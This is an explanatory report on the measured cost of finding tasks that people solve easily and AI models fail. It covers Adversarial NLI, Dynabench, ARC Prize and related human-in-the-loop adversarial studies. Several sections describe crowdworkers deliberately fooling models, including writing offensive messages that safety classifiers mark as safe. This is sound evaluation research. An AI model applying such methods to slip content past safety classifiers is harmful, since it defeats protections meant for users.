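# The cost of finding tasks that humans find easy and frontier AI models fail

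## What discovery cost measures and why it is watched

Some researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) by looking for tasks that ordinary people do easily and that frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, get wrong. These are mostly large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, and more recently images, to answer whatever a user asks. Discovery cost is the number of attempts, or the amount of time or money, it takes to find each new task of this kind. People watch it because it bears on whether the odd weaknesses of very capable models are disappearing, which ordinary test scores don't settle.

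The weaknesses are odd given what models can now do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of elementary questions, contrasts them with gold-medal performance at the world finals of university programming and help with computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One question in the exam shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong. Such errors are now infrequent. The five best models answer 96 to 98 percent of the exam's questions correctly on a single try, and 73 percent of the wrong answers concern visual perception. Helen Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, notes that the leading models of 2024 could answer about half of a set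 of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a drawing cross once or twice.

This unevenness is usually called jaggedness. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, traces the word to the "jagged frontier", a phrase he and his co-authors coined in 2023 to describe how AI does some work very well and other work very badly, with little relation to how hard people find it. A business that wants to leave a model unsupervised on a routine job needs to know that it will not fail at something trivial. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes, through a three-week public hackathon, to people who find tasks that frontier models still fail.

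### Transient or lasting

Some people hypothesize that jaggedness will fade as models improve. Toner doubts this, but explains their reasoning that once AI can do AI research, it can fix whatever it is still bad at. Some early measurements favor the hypothesis. In early 2025, the software company Salesforce found a gain of about 30 percent on questions that high-school students can solve with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Salesforce took this as a sign that such models may be less jagged as well as more capable.

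In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a single number, the jaggedness index, to track how unevenly a model performs relative to people. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, capping the result at three in either direction. The index is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks, so it is zero for a model that beats people, or trails them, by the same margin everywhere. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above human experts in competition mathematics and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 and 0.47 above the same baselines, for an index of 0.91. The newer model is therefore less jagged, but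 only on two tasks that the paper chose to illustrate the arithmetic. The index also covers only tasks that someone has already thought to include.

The rival hypothesis is that jaggedness will last. Toner argues for it on the grounds that the conditions that make AI improve quickly are uneven. Planning a child's summer lacks the clear signal of success that models can train on in mathematics and programming, and the unwritten knowledge of a university's finance office can't be put into a prompt the way a code base can. Mollick points to memory, since models do not permanently learn from the work they do, a problem that may prove harder to fix than the companies expect. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, observes that the unhumanlike failures have persisted as the systems have progressed, and cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that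 models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

These two camps can misunderstand each other because "jagged" can mean either that a model's abilities are uneven or that some of them are below human level. Mollick reports an argument by the writer Tomas Pueyo that human ability stays roughly where it is while AI ability grows, so AI will end up better than humans even at the things it is relatively bad at. Such a model would still be uneven, but a person could not expose a weakness in it with an easy puzzle. Toner says that continued jaggedness is consistent with AI overtaking people at most or all things in the long run. For anyone looking for human-easy tasks, what matters is whether models will still have abilities below human level.

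If the dips are filling in, failures on tasks that humans find easy should become scarce, and a searcher should have to go through more and more ideas to find one. If they are not, such failures should stay easy to find, no matter how many of the old ones the model makers have removed. This prediction assumes that searchers' skill and effort stay constant, which they rarely do.

### The cost of one verified failure

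A searcher pays for three things: thinking up a task, running it on the target model (the one they are trying to make fail), and having other people try it to confirm that the expected answer is right and that the task is easy for humans. A task is a verified failure if the model fails it and the human trials confirm both points.

The prices vary widely. ARC Prize (2025), a nonprofit that publishes puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, paid its human testers $115 to $150 for showing up and $5 for each task they solved, which came to $17 a task. It thinks $2 to $5 is attainable. Running a model can cost less than paying human testers, or far more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model cost about $26 a task in its economical setting and $4,560 in its most expensive one. Thinking up the tasks is the hardest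 part to price, and records of searches often leave it out.

With the parts added together, the cost of a verified failure is a simple ratio:

**cost per verified failure = (cost per attempt) ÷ (share of attempts that fail the model and pass the human check)**

If one attempt in five succeeds, a searcher needs five attempts on average to find one success, and the discovery cost includes all five. Researchers who hire people to write questions that fool a model have used versions of this measure for some years. *Models in the Loop* (2021) used the time per validated model-fooling example as a convenient single metric because it reflects both how fast the writers work and how often they succeed. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) multiplied the length of each session by the number of people in it and divided by the number of successes.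 People working alone needed about 26 person-minutes per success, pairs 46 and groups of three 74. The elapsed time per success was 23 to 26 minutes in all three arrangements, so working in groups increased the labor per success but not the elapsed time.

In an example with invented numbers, each attempt at writing a puzzle costs $5 for the writer's time, $1 for running the model and $4 for human testers, or $10 in total. Out of 100 attempts, the model fails 25, and 20 of those also pass the human check. Each verified failure therefore costs $10 ÷ 0.20 = $50. The table changes one input at a time.

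| Invented case | Cost per attempt | Model fails, of 100 | Also pass the human check | Cost per verified failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | 25 | 20 | $50 |
| Stronger model | $10 | 10 | 8 | $125 |
| Stricter human check | $10 | 25 | 8 | $125 |
| Model costs $16 to run | $25 | 25 | 20 | $125 |

The cost rises by the same amount in every case, but failures have become scarcer only in the case of the stronger model. (Sending testers only the 25 tasks the model failed would lower the starting cost to $35, but wouldn't change this conclusion.) The result in the "stricter check" row could also come from a writer who has run out of easy ideas and drifted toward puzzles that people fail too, in which case the rise does reflect scarcity. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the success rate and the details of the human check as well as the dollar figure.

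The human check also catches mistakes by the searchers, since someone paid to fool a model has a motive to believe that the model is wrong. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), in which people wrote questions about images, therefore recorded two error rates, one for the failures that the question writers claimed and another for those that other people confirmed. The writers needed about five tries and four minutes for each question that fooled the model.

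The cost also depends on whether the searcher wants a single failure or a whole class of them. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, says in MLOps Community's *Greg Kamradt* (2025) that one-off questions are easy to find. (A common example is asking a model to count the letters in "strawberry".) In his experience, it is much harder to find a domain that yields some 200 questions of the same kind, enough to measure anything. So the cost of finding a one-off could stay flat while the cost of finding a new class rose, and a report of "another silly mistake" is evidence only about one-offs.

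### How easy is easy

Every figure for discovery cost depends on the human bar, the test a task must pass to count as human-easy. The bars in use differ more than their descriptions suggest. Kelly and colleagues want tasks that a majority of people can complete. ARC Prize included a test task in ARC-AGI-2, its second set of puzzles, only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. In Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, Kamradt says that the people who took those puzzles averaged 66 percent (the launch announcement gives 60 percent), and that the pooled answers of five to ten people will include a correct one for every task.

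"The average tester scores 66 percent" describes a collection of tasks, and it would be true even if everyone solved two-thirds of them and hardly anyone solved the rest. "Most people solve it" and "two of ten testers solve it" both describe each task, but the second is a much weaker claim. Suppose only one person in five can solve a certain puzzle. If ten people picked at random try it, there is about a 62 percent chance that at least two will solve it, but less than a 1 percent chance that a majority will.

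ARC Prize's low bar for human success is legitimate. It establishes that a task is solvable, has a definite answer and needs no specialist training, and ARC Prize gave people the same two attempts that it gives models. But a low bar reduces the cost of each verified failure, because more candidate tasks pass, and makes each failure less surprising. A model's failure on a puzzle that most people also fail is weak evidence of anything peculiar to machines.

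The human standard of comparison also varies. In December 2024 ARC Prize expected "a smart human" to score above 95 percent on ARC-AGI-2 without training. In the MLOps Community interview, Kamradt says the bar is a capable human and the testing does not support a claim about the average one. In the Scientific American interview, also from 2025, he says the average human can do these tasks. An average score of 60 or 66 percent fits his MLOps Community statement better.

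### Scores and durability

A benchmark is a fixed list of tasks, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Discovery cost is the effort needed to find new tasks that humans find easy and the model fails. The o3 preview scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of ARC puzzles, and by ARC Prize's estimate about 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format. Neither score measures the effort it took to make the new puzzles, which had been in development since 2022. A model can score high on a benchmark whether the next list of such tasks would take an afternoon or years to write.

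Durability is a separate measure of how long new models keep failing a task after the failure is found. ARC-AGI-1 took little effort to create, and its tasks stayed hard for years. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised it, made about 1,000 tasks himself in 2019. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero on them in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5 percent in 2024. Other failures are easy to find but short-lived. Mollick describes how a weakness can look permanent until a laboratory decides that it is holding everything else back, works on it and removes it all at once, as happened with illegible text and incoherent detail in AI-made images.

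Jaggedness can last even if no particular failure does. Model makers might fix every published failure within weeks, but if searchers could find new ones the next month at the same cost, jaggedness would persist. Conversely, a few failures might survive for years after searchers had stopped being able to find new ones. Someone who tracked only how quickly models solve old benchmarks would misjudge both cases.

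### When nobody can find another

Chollet and Mike Knoop, the co-founders of ARC Prize, have tied the end of this search to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as a person. In the December 2024 post on o3's results, Chollet denied that o3 was AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks, and wrote that people will know AGI is here when creating tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible". In a January 2025 foreword, published by ARC Prize (2025), he and Knoop gave future versions of the benchmark the aim of shrinking the gap between people and AI "towards zero". The announcement of ARC-AGI-2 that March defined AGI as the point when the gap is zero and no tasks remain that "we can find" to challenge AI.

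Taken literally, the standard is severe, because a system that outdid people at everything else would not count as AGI if it failed a single trivial task. People would fail the same test in reverse, since many tasks are easy for machines and hard for humans. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* also defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. Under that definition, a shortage of human-easy tasks that AI fails is only a sign of AGI, and it could be misleading.

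The direct objection is to the words "we can find", because puzzle-makers may run out of ideas while models still have many failures. If a team knows ten kinds of trick and a model has been trained on all ten, the team's discovery cost will rise sharply, even though an eleventh kind of failure, which nobody on the team has thought of, could be as common as ever. This is a realistic worry, because some failures come to light only when people put a model to work. Toner recalls one that a designer of grid puzzles would be unlikely to think of. In an experiment, the company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop. When Claude was offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, it said it would consider the offer and did not really take it up.

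Under Kamradt's version of the criterion, which he calls an "observational definition", there is no AGI as long as ARC Prize "or humanity in general" can still find problems that people can do and AI cannot. Including humanity in general answers the worry that a single team might miss such problems because it is tired. Kelly and colleagues in effect drew on this wider group when they started their exam from errors that users had posted on social media. Widening the search does less about blind spots that everybody shares, and it makes the arrival of AGI hard to date, since nothing marks the point at which humanity in general has given up looking.

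Under this criterion, one verified failure is enough to show that the gap is still open. A search that finds no failures is evidence that the gap has closed only to the extent that the search was good, and judging that requires knowing how many people looked, how they searched and what they spent.

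## Adversarial NLI, 2019: three rounds of writing against a stronger model each time

In 2019 researchers, most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, paid crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write sentences that a language model would misjudge. They retrained the model on the results and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports how often the writers succeeded, how many tries they needed and how long they took. These figures show how the effort needed to find failures changed as the model improved.

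The task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a passage and a sentence about it, then decides whether the passage makes the sentence definitely correct ("entailment"), definitely incorrect ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). In one example, a news report says a motorcyclist left the road and hit a lamppost. A crowdworker wrote, "The Lamppost was stationary." The correct answer is "entailment", since lampposts don't move, and the two people who checked it agreed, but the model answered "neutral".

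### How a round worked

A worker received a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. The worker immediately saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker wrote another sentence for the same passage and label. Workers had up to five tries in round 1 and ten in rounds 2 and 3. If the model was wrong, the worker explained why they thought it had failed.

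Two other people then labeled the sentence. If both chose the writer's label, the sentence counted as a verified model failure, and if they split, a third person broke the tie. When the checkers agreed on a different label, their label replaced the writer's and the sentence went only into the training data. The researchers discarded sentences on which nobody agreed.

A sentence therefore passed if two people, out of at most three, agreed with the writer's label. This is a meaningful check, but not a strict one, because a sentence has an even chance of passing if only half of all people would choose the writer's label. One sentence that passed was based on a passage about an Indian politician whose younger brother was a novelist. It said the politician had a brother who was "a novelist and a politician". The correct label was "neutral", because the passage does not say whether the brother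 also went into politics. The model chose "entailment", and so did one of the three checkers.

After each round, the researchers set aside some verified failures as a test set and trained a new model on the rest of the material, including sentences that had not fooled the old one. For round 1, they trained BERT, which Google had released in 2018, on more than 900,000 ordinary NLI examples. For round 2, they switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model from Facebook, and added a fact-checking dataset and the round 1 sentences to the training data. They trained several copies and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. Round 3 used RoBERTa again, with the round 2 sentences added to its training data. Rounds 1 and 2 had used only text from Wikipedia, and round 3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides. The collection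 grew from about 19,000 sentences in round 1 to 47,000 in round 2 and 103,000 in round 3.

### What a failure cost

In the table, a claimed failure is a sentence that the model labeled differently from the writer, whether or not other people later agreed with the writer. Sentences per verified failure is one divided by the verified model error rate. Nie and colleagues reported the other figures.

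| Round | Claimed failures | Verified failures | Sentences per verified failure | Tries (mean / median) | Seconds (mean / median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Wikipedia) | 29.68% | 18.33% | 5.5 | 3.4 / 2 | 199 / 125 |
| 2 (Wikipedia) | 16.59% | 8.07% | 12.4 | 6.4 / 4 | 355 / 189 |
| 3 (all texts) | 17.47% | 8.60% | 11.6 | 6.4 / 4 | 284 / 157 |
| 3 (Wikipedia only) | 14.79% | 6.92% | 14.5 | 7.4 / 5 | 337 / 190 |

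Writers in round 2 needed more than twice as many sentences for each verified failure as in round 1, nearly twice as many tries, and about 80 percent more time on average.

The number of tries is much lower than the number of sentences per verified failure, although both seem to measure the same thing. The paper's table describes the tries as "per verified" example, but its text describes them as attempts on a passage until the model erred or the writer reached the limit. The text's description fits the numbers better, because dividing all the sentences by the claimed failures gives 3.4, 6.0, 5.7 and 6.8, close to the reported means. The count of tries therefore seems to stop when the model errs, even if the checkers later reject the sentence. Sentences per verified failure includes the rejected ones, so it is the better measure of the effort needed to find a failure. The median number of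 tries is even lower than the mean because a minority of passages took many tries.

The share of claimed failures that the checkers confirmed fell from 62 percent in round 1 to 49 percent in round 2 and 47 percent on the Wikipedia passages of round 3. This drop explains part of the rise in effort. Between rounds 1 and 2, the model became about 1.8 times as hard to fool, and each confirmed failure took about 1.3 times as many claimed ones, which together give the 2.3-fold increase. The rule for passing the check had not changed, so writers were probably producing more sentences whose correct label was open to dispute.

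These rejections also took work that the figures for tries and seconds leave out. At least two people checked each claimed failure, so a verified failure took an average of at least 3.2 judgments in round 1 and 4.1 in round 2.

### Search effort as a measure of the model

Nie and colleagues wrote that the error rate is a useful way to evaluate a model, with a lower rate meaning a better model, "assuming constant annotator quality and context-difficulty". They said the number of tries and the time spent were useful for the same purpose, and took the increases in both as a sign that the rounds were getting harder.

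A few months earlier, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) had asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. Emily Dinan and Jason Weston worked on both papers. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries for each. As the classifier was retrained, the average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then 1.6, which the researchers took as a sign that the task was getting harder. Workers judged for themselves whether their messages were offensive, so the score measured claimed failures. Adversarial NLI added the human check and the counts of tries and time.

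Some of the same researchers later built a public platform around the idea. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) called a model's error rate against people trying to fool it "a concrete metric" of progress. They wrote that fooling models was "not as easy as it used to be", and cited the fall in the error rate to below one in ten in Adversarial NLI. They also expected expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowdworkers. If so, the error rate depends on the writers as well as the model, and treating a lower rate as progress depends heavily on the writers' skill staying constant.

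### What else changed between the rounds

The assumptions did not hold well. Between rounds 1 and 2, the researchers doubled the limit on tries, raised the pay, replaced BERT with RoBERTa and added the new training data.

A higher limit can lower the error rate even if the model stays the same, because writers then make more tries on difficult passages. Suppose each try has a 50 percent chance of success on half of the passages and a 10 percent chance on the rest. With a limit of five tries, about 23 percent of the sentences fool the model. With a limit of ten, about 19 percent do. Doubling the limit can at most double the number of sentences written for each passage, and writers keep every success they would have had under the old limit, so the change cannot cut the error rate by more than half. The verified rate fell by 56 percent, so the new limit may explain some of the drop but not all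 of it.

Higher pay probably had the opposite effect. Better-paid writers might try harder, and so need fewer sentences and minutes per failure than they would have at the old rate. Nie and colleagues do not report the pay amounts, so the cost in dollars is unknown.

The change of model matters more, because it mixes two reasons why failures took more sentences to find. One is repair, in which training on known failures removes them. The other is that RoBERTa was a better model. The round 1 test set, which consists entirely of sentences that BERT got wrong, gives a rough estimate of each effect. RoBERTa, trained only on ordinary NLI data, got 47.6 percent of them right. BERT, retrained on the other sentences from round 1, got 44.2 percent. Guessing would get about 33 percent. Replacing the model helped about as much as repairing the old one on this test, so repair can't explain all of the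 rise from 5.5 sentences per failure to 12.4.

The cleanest comparison is between round 2 and the Wikipedia part of round 3. Both used the same kind of model, limit on tries and kind of text, and the main deliberate change was the addition of some 45,000 training sentences from round 2. The number of sentences written per verified failure rose 17 percent, from 12.4 to 14.5. Slides for a conference talk, also called *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020), show the Wikipedia figures separately. The median time per verified failure was almost the same, 189.1 seconds in round 2 and 189.6 in round 3, and the mean fell slightly. Writers spent about 46 seconds on each try instead of 56, perhaps because they were more practiced or better paid. The added training data made failures modestly scarcer, but faster writing canceled out the effect on the writers' time.

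Writers found failures more easily on the new kinds of text. The totals imply a verified error rate of about 9.0 percent outside Wikipedia, or about 11 sentences per failure, compared with 6.9 percent on Wikipedia in the same round, or 14.5 sentences per failure. Between rounds 2 and 3, the number of sentences needed per failure rose on Wikipedia text, but the easier new text hid this rise in the overall figures. Dinan and colleagues saw a larger effect of this kind when they asked workers to write offensive replies within a conversation instead of single messages. The average score rose back from 1.6 to 2.89, even though the workers faced the best classifier so far.

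### Which tricks stopped working

If retraining on the failures repairs the model, the tricks that fool it in one round should account for a smaller share of its failures in the next. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) tested this on the 3,200 verified failures in the project's development sets. A linguist spent several hundred hours labeling the kinds of reasoning each one required. Reasoning about numbers, such as working out an age from a date of birth, was involved in 40.8 percent of the failures in round 1, 38.5 percent in round 2 and 20.3 percent in round 3. The share involving basic steps, such as comparison, negation and the use of "and" or "or", rose from 31.4 to 50.2 percent.

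Retraining could explain part of this pattern. As Williams and colleagues describe it, a model trained on number tricks should get better at them, so writers who use them succeed less often and try something else. But the share of number tricks fell by only 2 points after the first retraining, when the passages still came from Wikipedia. It fell by 18 points in round 3, when the text changed too. Wikipedia articles often open with dates, and by Nie and colleagues' count, numbers appeared in more than 70 percent of the passages in rounds 1 and 2 but only 42 percent in round 3. Writers may have used fewer number tricks partly because fewer passages contained numbers.

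People without special training kept finding failures, and Nie and colleagues concluded that such writers could fool the best models "with relative ease". The failures extended beyond a single copy of the model, since the RoBERTa models that served as targets in rounds 2 and 3 got only about 20 percent of those rounds' test items right, well below chance.

"Relative ease" may slightly overstate how easily the writers fooled the model. On an ordinary NLI dataset, not written to fool a model, the round 2 version of RoBERTa disagreed with the official label about 9 percent of the time. When crowdworkers were paid to fool it and could see its answers, the rate rose to 16.6 percent before the human check. The comparison is loose because the passages were longer than those in the ordinary dataset, but it suggests that deliberate effort less than doubled the rate of apparent errors.

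### The old failures in 2026

Models kept failing on these three rounds for years. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored between 34 and 40 percent on them, hardly better than guessing. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, the largest of them Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and none exceeded 70 percent on round 3. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) reported averages over all three rounds of 77.9 percent for the reasoning model Grok 4.7 (on a sample of the items), 75.2 percent for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B and 71.4 percent for GPT-4o. The paper did not test the newest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which may do better. By comparison, the original RoBERTa gets 56.1 percent. Small open models still do poorly on round 3, where *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) measured scores of about 45 to 62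 for six of them with no worked examples in the prompt.

Grok 4.7's score of 78 percent is about seven points below a typical person's, since individual checkers chose the writer's label only 84 to 86 percent of the time. Its 22 percent error rate therefore overstates how often it fails easy questions. Some of the official answers are also questionable. In one development item, the passage says that someone gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing. The official answer is that this contradicts the statement that he gave some of it, but by the ordinary rules of logic it does not. Another item states that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, because the original film came out in 1978 and the remake in 2004. This was correct in 2019, but a model that knows the current year should now reject it, and would be marked wrong for doing so.

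Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested eight models on 148 new NLI items that avoid the best-known giveaway words, keeping only items on which the human labels matched the intended answer. The models got 93 to 98 percent right, which suggests that they now fail on perhaps 2 to 7 of every 100 ordinary, clearly labeled inferences. Nobody wrote these items to fool a model, so we can't infer from them how many sentences a paid writer would need today to find a failure.

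## Twenty rounds against an updated model, and the same method on images and other language tasks

The rounds of Adversarial NLI differed in too many ways to show how much harder retraining alone made the search. Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran a longer search with better controls. For 20 rounds, crowdworkers wrote sentences about the same small set of passages. The task was a simpler form of inference, in which a sentence either follows from the passage or does not. Writers earned a bonus for fooling the model, and three other people checked their labels.

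The researchers collected sentences in three ways. In the first, writers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, starting from RoBERTa-large, the kind of model Adversarial NLI used in its later rounds. In the second, they tried to fool the same starting model throughout. In the third, they wrote without a model.

The unchanging model serves as a control. Over 20 rounds, writers find failures more easily as they gain practice, but they also run short of ideas, especially about the same few passages, which makes failures harder to find. Both effects also occur when people attack a fixed model, so a gap that opens between the two groups reflects the retraining. Adversarial NLI had no such comparison, because nobody kept attacking the first model while others attacked its successors. When its writers began to spend less time on each try, the study couldn't determine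 whether practice, pay or the model was the cause.

Even this control is imperfect, because someone who finds a trick that works on a fixed model can reuse it in every later round, while someone facing a retrained model has to look for another. The fixed model may therefore keep producing very similar failures.

Wallace and colleagues published the fooling rates for each round only as a graph, so their study gives no number of attempts per failure. They found that models trained on the sentences written against the updated model made 26 percent fewer errors, on a test set compiled by experts, than models trained on sentences written with no model present. The sentences were also harder and more varied, with fewer patterns that let a model guess the label. Writers should find fewer failures in a model that makes fewer errors. If their success rate also fell by 26 percent, each failure would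 take about 35 percent more attempts.

### Attacking the old and the repaired model

Two other projects measured the effect of extra training more directly, by having people attack models with and without it. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) used a classifier meant to catch descriptions of injury. Contractors working by hand took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in one retrained on earlier attacks, a 2.2-fold increase (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5).

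A tool that helped the contractors rewrite texts cut the time they needed to beat the original classifier from 20 minutes to 13. Retraining the classifier roughly doubled the time for people using the tool as well, which implies about 26 minutes. A team that adopted the tool between rounds would therefore have seen its time rise only from 20 minutes to about 26, and would have missed most of the effect of retraining.

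The second project, *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), was on reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question by picking out words from a passage. The researchers trained a program on questions that had fooled earlier models, used it to write many more, and added these to the target model's training data. Crowdworkers fooled the resulting model 8.8 percent of the time, compared with 17.6 percent for the best model trained without the machine-written questions. They therefore needed 11.4 questions per verified failure instead of 5.7, although the researchers had not paid people to find more failures for the training data.

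Both effects are much larger than the 17 percent rise between the two most comparable parts of Adversarial NLI. The amount and kind of training differed in each case, so there is no reason to expect the effects to be the same size.

### Reading comprehension, hate speech and images

Reading comprehension has the longest series of such searches. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write questions against BiDAF (an older design), BERT and RoBERTa in separate experiments. The worker highlighted the right answer in the passage, and the question counted as a claimed failure if the model's answer didn't overlap enough with the worker's. A year later, *Models in the Loop* set crowdworkers against ELECTRA, a stronger model trained on the questions from *Beat the AI* and on machine-written ones.

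For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired 20 people at £16 an hour and trained them to write hateful and harmless messages that a RoBERTa hate speech classifier would mislabel. The researchers retrained the classifier after each of four rounds. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* targeted the model that won a 2020 competition in answering questions about photographs.

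In the table, "claimed" and "verified" mean the same as they do for Adversarial NLI. The number of tries is one divided by the error rate, with the researchers' own count in brackets where they gave one.

| Task | Year | Target model | Error rate | Tries per failure | Time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (Adversarial NLI) | 2019 | BERT, then RoBERTa | 9.5% verified | 10.5 (3.4 to 6.4) | 3.3 to 5.9 min |
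| Reading comprehension | 2020 | BiDAF | 59.4% claimed | 1.7 | 1.8 min |
| Reading comprehension | 2020 | BERT | 47.1% claimed | 2.1 | 2.4 min |
| Reading comprehension | 2020 | RoBERTa | 44.0% claimed | 2.3 | 2.3 min |
| Reading comprehension | 2021 | RoBERTa, without machine-written questions | 17.6% verified | 5.7 | not given |
| Reading comprehension | 2021 | RoBERTa, with machine-written questions | 8.8% verified | 11.4 | not given |
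| Reading comprehension | 2021 | ELECTRA, with machine-written questions | 1.86% verified | 54 | 81 min |
| Hate speech, round 1 | 2020 | RoBERTa | 54.7% verified | 1.8 | not given |
| Hate speech, round 4 | 2020 | RoBERTa, retrained | 27.7% verified | 3.6 | not given |
| Questions about images | 2021 | MoViE+MCAN | 37.7% verified | 2.7 (5.3) | 3.8 min |
| Descriptions of injury | 2022 | Original classifier | not given | not given | 20 min |
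| Descriptions of injury | 2022 | Retrained classifier | not given | not given | 44 min |

(The 2020 reading comprehension times assume that workers wrote all five questions allowed in each paid task. If they wrote fewer, each failure took longer.)

The rise in reading comprehension, from about 2 tries to 54, is the steepest in the table, but only part of it comes from better models. In 2020, workers kept rewriting a question until it fooled the model. In 2021, workers writing against ELECTRA could also submit questions it answered correctly, and they earned a bonus for each one that fooled it. Three people also reviewed every question. *Models in the Loop* attributes the drop from 8.8 to 1.86 percent mainly to a more robust model and a tighter check, without saying how much each contributed.

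Other workers in the same project wrote questions without trying to fool a model. Their questions fooled ELECTRA 0.63 percent of the time, so workers who were trying to fool it and could see its answers succeeded only about three times as often. It is hard to tell from this how well determined writers would have done, because the bonus may have been too small to justify much extra thought.

Giving the writers help reduced the time per verified failure even more than the bonus did. In the most efficient arrangement, a second AI model suggested an answer and a question, which the writer could accept, edit or replace. This model had learned from earlier questions that fooled models, and it put forward the suggestions that ELECTRA was doing worst on. The error rate rose to 9.46 percent, and the median time per verified failure fell from 81 minutes to 11. ELECTRA was as good as before, so most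 of its apparent robustness against human writers had come from the difficulty of searching without help.

The pattern differs for hate speech, where the error rate fell from 54.7 percent to 34.3 after the first retraining and to 27.8 after the second, then barely changed, at 27.7. Vidgen and colleagues think these figures understate the model's improvement, since the writers were becoming more skilled. They also changed the instructions, giving writers a list of known weaknesses in round 2 and sending them to real hate sites for inspiration in rounds 3 and 4. In each of the last three rounds, about half the messages were small rewrites of existing ones, made without seeing the model's answers, so the error rate only partly reflects live attempts to fool the model.

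The leveling-off is still notable because the model did so well on a fixed test. Its accuracy on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test messages, rose from 60 percent in round 1 to about 95 percent in round 4. But the trained writers were still fooling the model with more than one message in four, which the HateCheck score alone would not have suggested. Some of the known weaknesses given to writers in round 2 resemble those HateCheck tests for, which may have raised the score.

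### Were images really easier?

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* concludes that fooling models is "a lot easier for VQA than for NLI", based on verified error rates of 37.7 percent for visual question answering (VQA) and 9.5 percent for natural language inference (NLI). The difference in tries and time is much smaller. Writers took 5.3 tries and 3.8 minutes on average to fool the VQA model, well within the range for the three rounds of Adversarial NLI.

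The image figures are also inconsistent. If the model failed 37.7 percent of all the writers' questions, writers should have needed 2.7 tries for each success, half the reported number. The discrepancy may arise because the total of 75,669 questions leaves out some attempts, such as those on images that a writer gave up on. The true error rate would then be lower.

There is better evidence that the image failures were easy to confirm. Checkers upheld 86 percent of the failures that writers claimed, compared with 47 to 62 percent in Adversarial NLI. People scored 91 percent on the finished questions, compared with 81 percent on an ordinary set of questions about images. The researchers suggest that writers who have to decide whether a model is wrong may ask more specific questions. One question was how many cartoon drawings were on a cat's tie. The correct answer was four, but two models answered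 one and a third model answered two.

So fooling the image model was probably easier than fooling the inference models, though perhaps not four times as easy. The failures were also closer to the kind of task this search is after, one that people do without trouble. (Vision was still the main source of errors in Humanity's First Exam in 2026.)

On text, the failures tended to become harder for people as the models improved. Bartolo and colleagues counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer. By this lenient standard, about 88 percent of the questions that BiDAF failed were answerable, compared with 85 percent for BERT and 83 percent for RoBERTa. A single person's score, with partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 78.5 to 76.9 to 73.7 across the same three sets. In the hate speech project, agreement among the checkers fell from 0.82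 in round 2 to 0.55 and then 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Later rounds contained more veiled hostility, on which people often disagree.

Because of this drift, which probably occurred in Adversarial NLI too, an error rate can hold steady while failures on examples that humans find easy become rarer, especially if the check requires only one matching answer out of three. The drift may partly explain the flat hate speech rate.

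### The price in dollars

Kiela and colleagues report that each Adversarial NLI example cost about $1 to write and check, a figure they got from the dataset's makers, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary inference datasets. If the $1 covers every sentence, including those that did not fool the model, a verified failure cost about $10.50 on average.

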